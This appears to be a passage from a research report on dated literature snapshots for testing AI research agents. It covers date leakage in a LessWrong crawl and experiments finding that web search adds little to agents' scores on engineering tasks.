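A newer crawl, *lesswrong 260509*, covers only LessWrong, but includes all topics there, not just alignment. It contains 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments, collected between 6 and 9 May 2026, and gives a posting date for every comment. Multiplying the counts by the average lengths gives about 61 million words of posts and 96 million words of comments, so an archive without comments would lose more than half the text. The crawl leaves out shortform posts, brief notes that often contain early ideas. For example, *Ryan Greenblatt — LessWrong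 Writing*, a collection by the Hugging Face user abhayesian, contains 66 posts, 50 shortform posts and 1,123 comments by Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, up to March 2026.

The crawl stores each post as it stood in May 2026, without an edit date. Suppose an author wrote a post in 2024 about training models on insecure code, then added a line in March 2025 saying that this causes misaligned behaviour on unrelated questions. The crawl would list the post under its 2024 date with the new line included. An agent tested on emergent misalignment with a cutoff of 1 February 2025 could read the answer in a post that passes the date filter. Comments also need their own dates, because a 2026 reply can appear under a 2020 post. Scores and editors' awards also date from the crawl, so ranking posts by score would favour those that readers later came to value.

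Builders could avoid these leaks if they had the old versions. *New versions of posts in Map and Territory and How To* describes a LessWrong revision system, introduced for new editions of two books, that lets readers open past versions of posts and marks comments made on those versions. For ordinary posts, the site does not display the history, although it is technically accessible through the programming interface, according to a reply in *How to see the last update date of a post*. LessWrong's guide for AI agents lists ways to search and to read posts and comments, but no option for requesting a past version or setting a cutoff date.

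Without those versions, the date of the crawl determines which tests can use it. For a cutoff after 9 May 2026, every text in *lesswrong 260509* is safe because the crawler saved it before the cutoff, and the crawl lacks only what people wrote between the two dates. For an earlier cutoff, an evaluator needs an older capture of each post or has to accept some leakage. For future tests, it would be best to crawl the forums regularly and keep every copy.

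### Search in engineering tasks

These losses matter only if agents make good use of the literature they do get. Cole and colleagues tested this on the 26 engineering tasks of OWE-Bench. Five models attempted each task eight times with search over a web snapshot and eight times without, for a total of 2,080 runs. The average task reward was 0.003 higher with search (95% confidence interval −0.011 to 0.018), on a scale where 1 is roughly the best attainable result.

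This estimates the effect of offering search rather than using it, because agents searched in only 13% of the runs that allowed it. If offering search had no effect on the other 87%, the upper end of the interval would be consistent with a large gain, about 0.14, in each run where agents searched.

Cole and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up in which they told Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to look into earlier work on the problem before coding. All but one of the 80 runs, across five tasks, searched the web. They scored the same on average as runs with a matching instruction but no web access, with a confidence interval for the difference from −0.035 to 0.035. For comparison, halving the time limit lowered these two models' average score by 0.091 in another five-task experiment. This is much better evidence that search adds little, but it covers only two models and five tasks, and the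 runs without web access were done two days later.

Cole and colleagues reviewed 363 runs that had used the web, including some from outside the main comparison, to see what agents did with their searches. Retrieved material changed the final product in 110 of them. The reviewers judged that it improved the product in 72 of these, made it neither better nor worse in 3 and had an unclear effect in 35. They found no case where it made the product worse, but in three other runs the agents spent at least two hours on ideas from the web that they later abandoned.

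Of the 180 retrieved ideas that reached a final product, 132 also appeared in the same model's runs without search. The agents often reached the same idea on their own, which could explain how search can help in individual runs and still leave the average unchanged. Search may still be useful for these ideas, because one that appears in one offline run out of eight may appear more reliably when the agent can look it up.

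The most useful finds were often small facts. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 had planned a faster GPU program but did not know the syntax of one instruction. It looked up the syntax and had a faster working version nine minutes later. For the same task, GPT-6.1 Sol borrowed a whole method, a way of computing exponentials that the installed software disables on that GPU, but dropped it after measuring a 2% to 20% slowdown.

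The choice of tasks limits what these results show about research in general. Cole and colleagues accepted a task only if adapting public work still left substantial engineering to do. On the tasks where they ran the closest public tools, none scored above 0.259 out of 1. They also gave the agents documentation and a working starting solution. The agents could not download code, data or models, so they could read about a method but had to build it themselves. Finding a published method would matter more in a task where that method solves most of the problem.

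### When access to the literature matters

The ResearchProofBench result seems to differ, because adding dated abstracts raised the proof score by 4.88 points out of 100. But the proof comparison is small, and a true gain of two or three points would be compatible with both studies. Proofs might also depend more on earlier work. An engineering agent can try a half-remembered method and measure whether it works, but a prover can't test a half-remembered theorem that way, and one missing lemma can leave the whole proof incomplete.

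The literature also seems to matter when an agent needs a fact it cannot work out by reasoning, such as the syntax of an instruction or the meaning of a column in a hospital cost dataset. Such facts tend to be in manuals, codebooks and repositories, which a snapshot of papers leaves out. Models can often rely on their training instead of the literature for well-known methods. Cole and colleagues note that agents often named the relevant method before searching for it.

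An agent has to search the literature to find out whether its result is novel, because it can't learn from reasoning or experiments whether someone else has already published it. If the earlier publication is missing from the collection, the result will look new.

Agents are also likely to need search most for work published after their knowledge cutoff, which they cannot remember. For a recent source paper, this work falls in the months just before the literature cutoff date, where collections often have the poorest coverage. As *IdeaTaste* points out, a preprint posted a few weeks before a snapshot has had little time to gather citations or enter an index, so a builder who relies on either will miss it.
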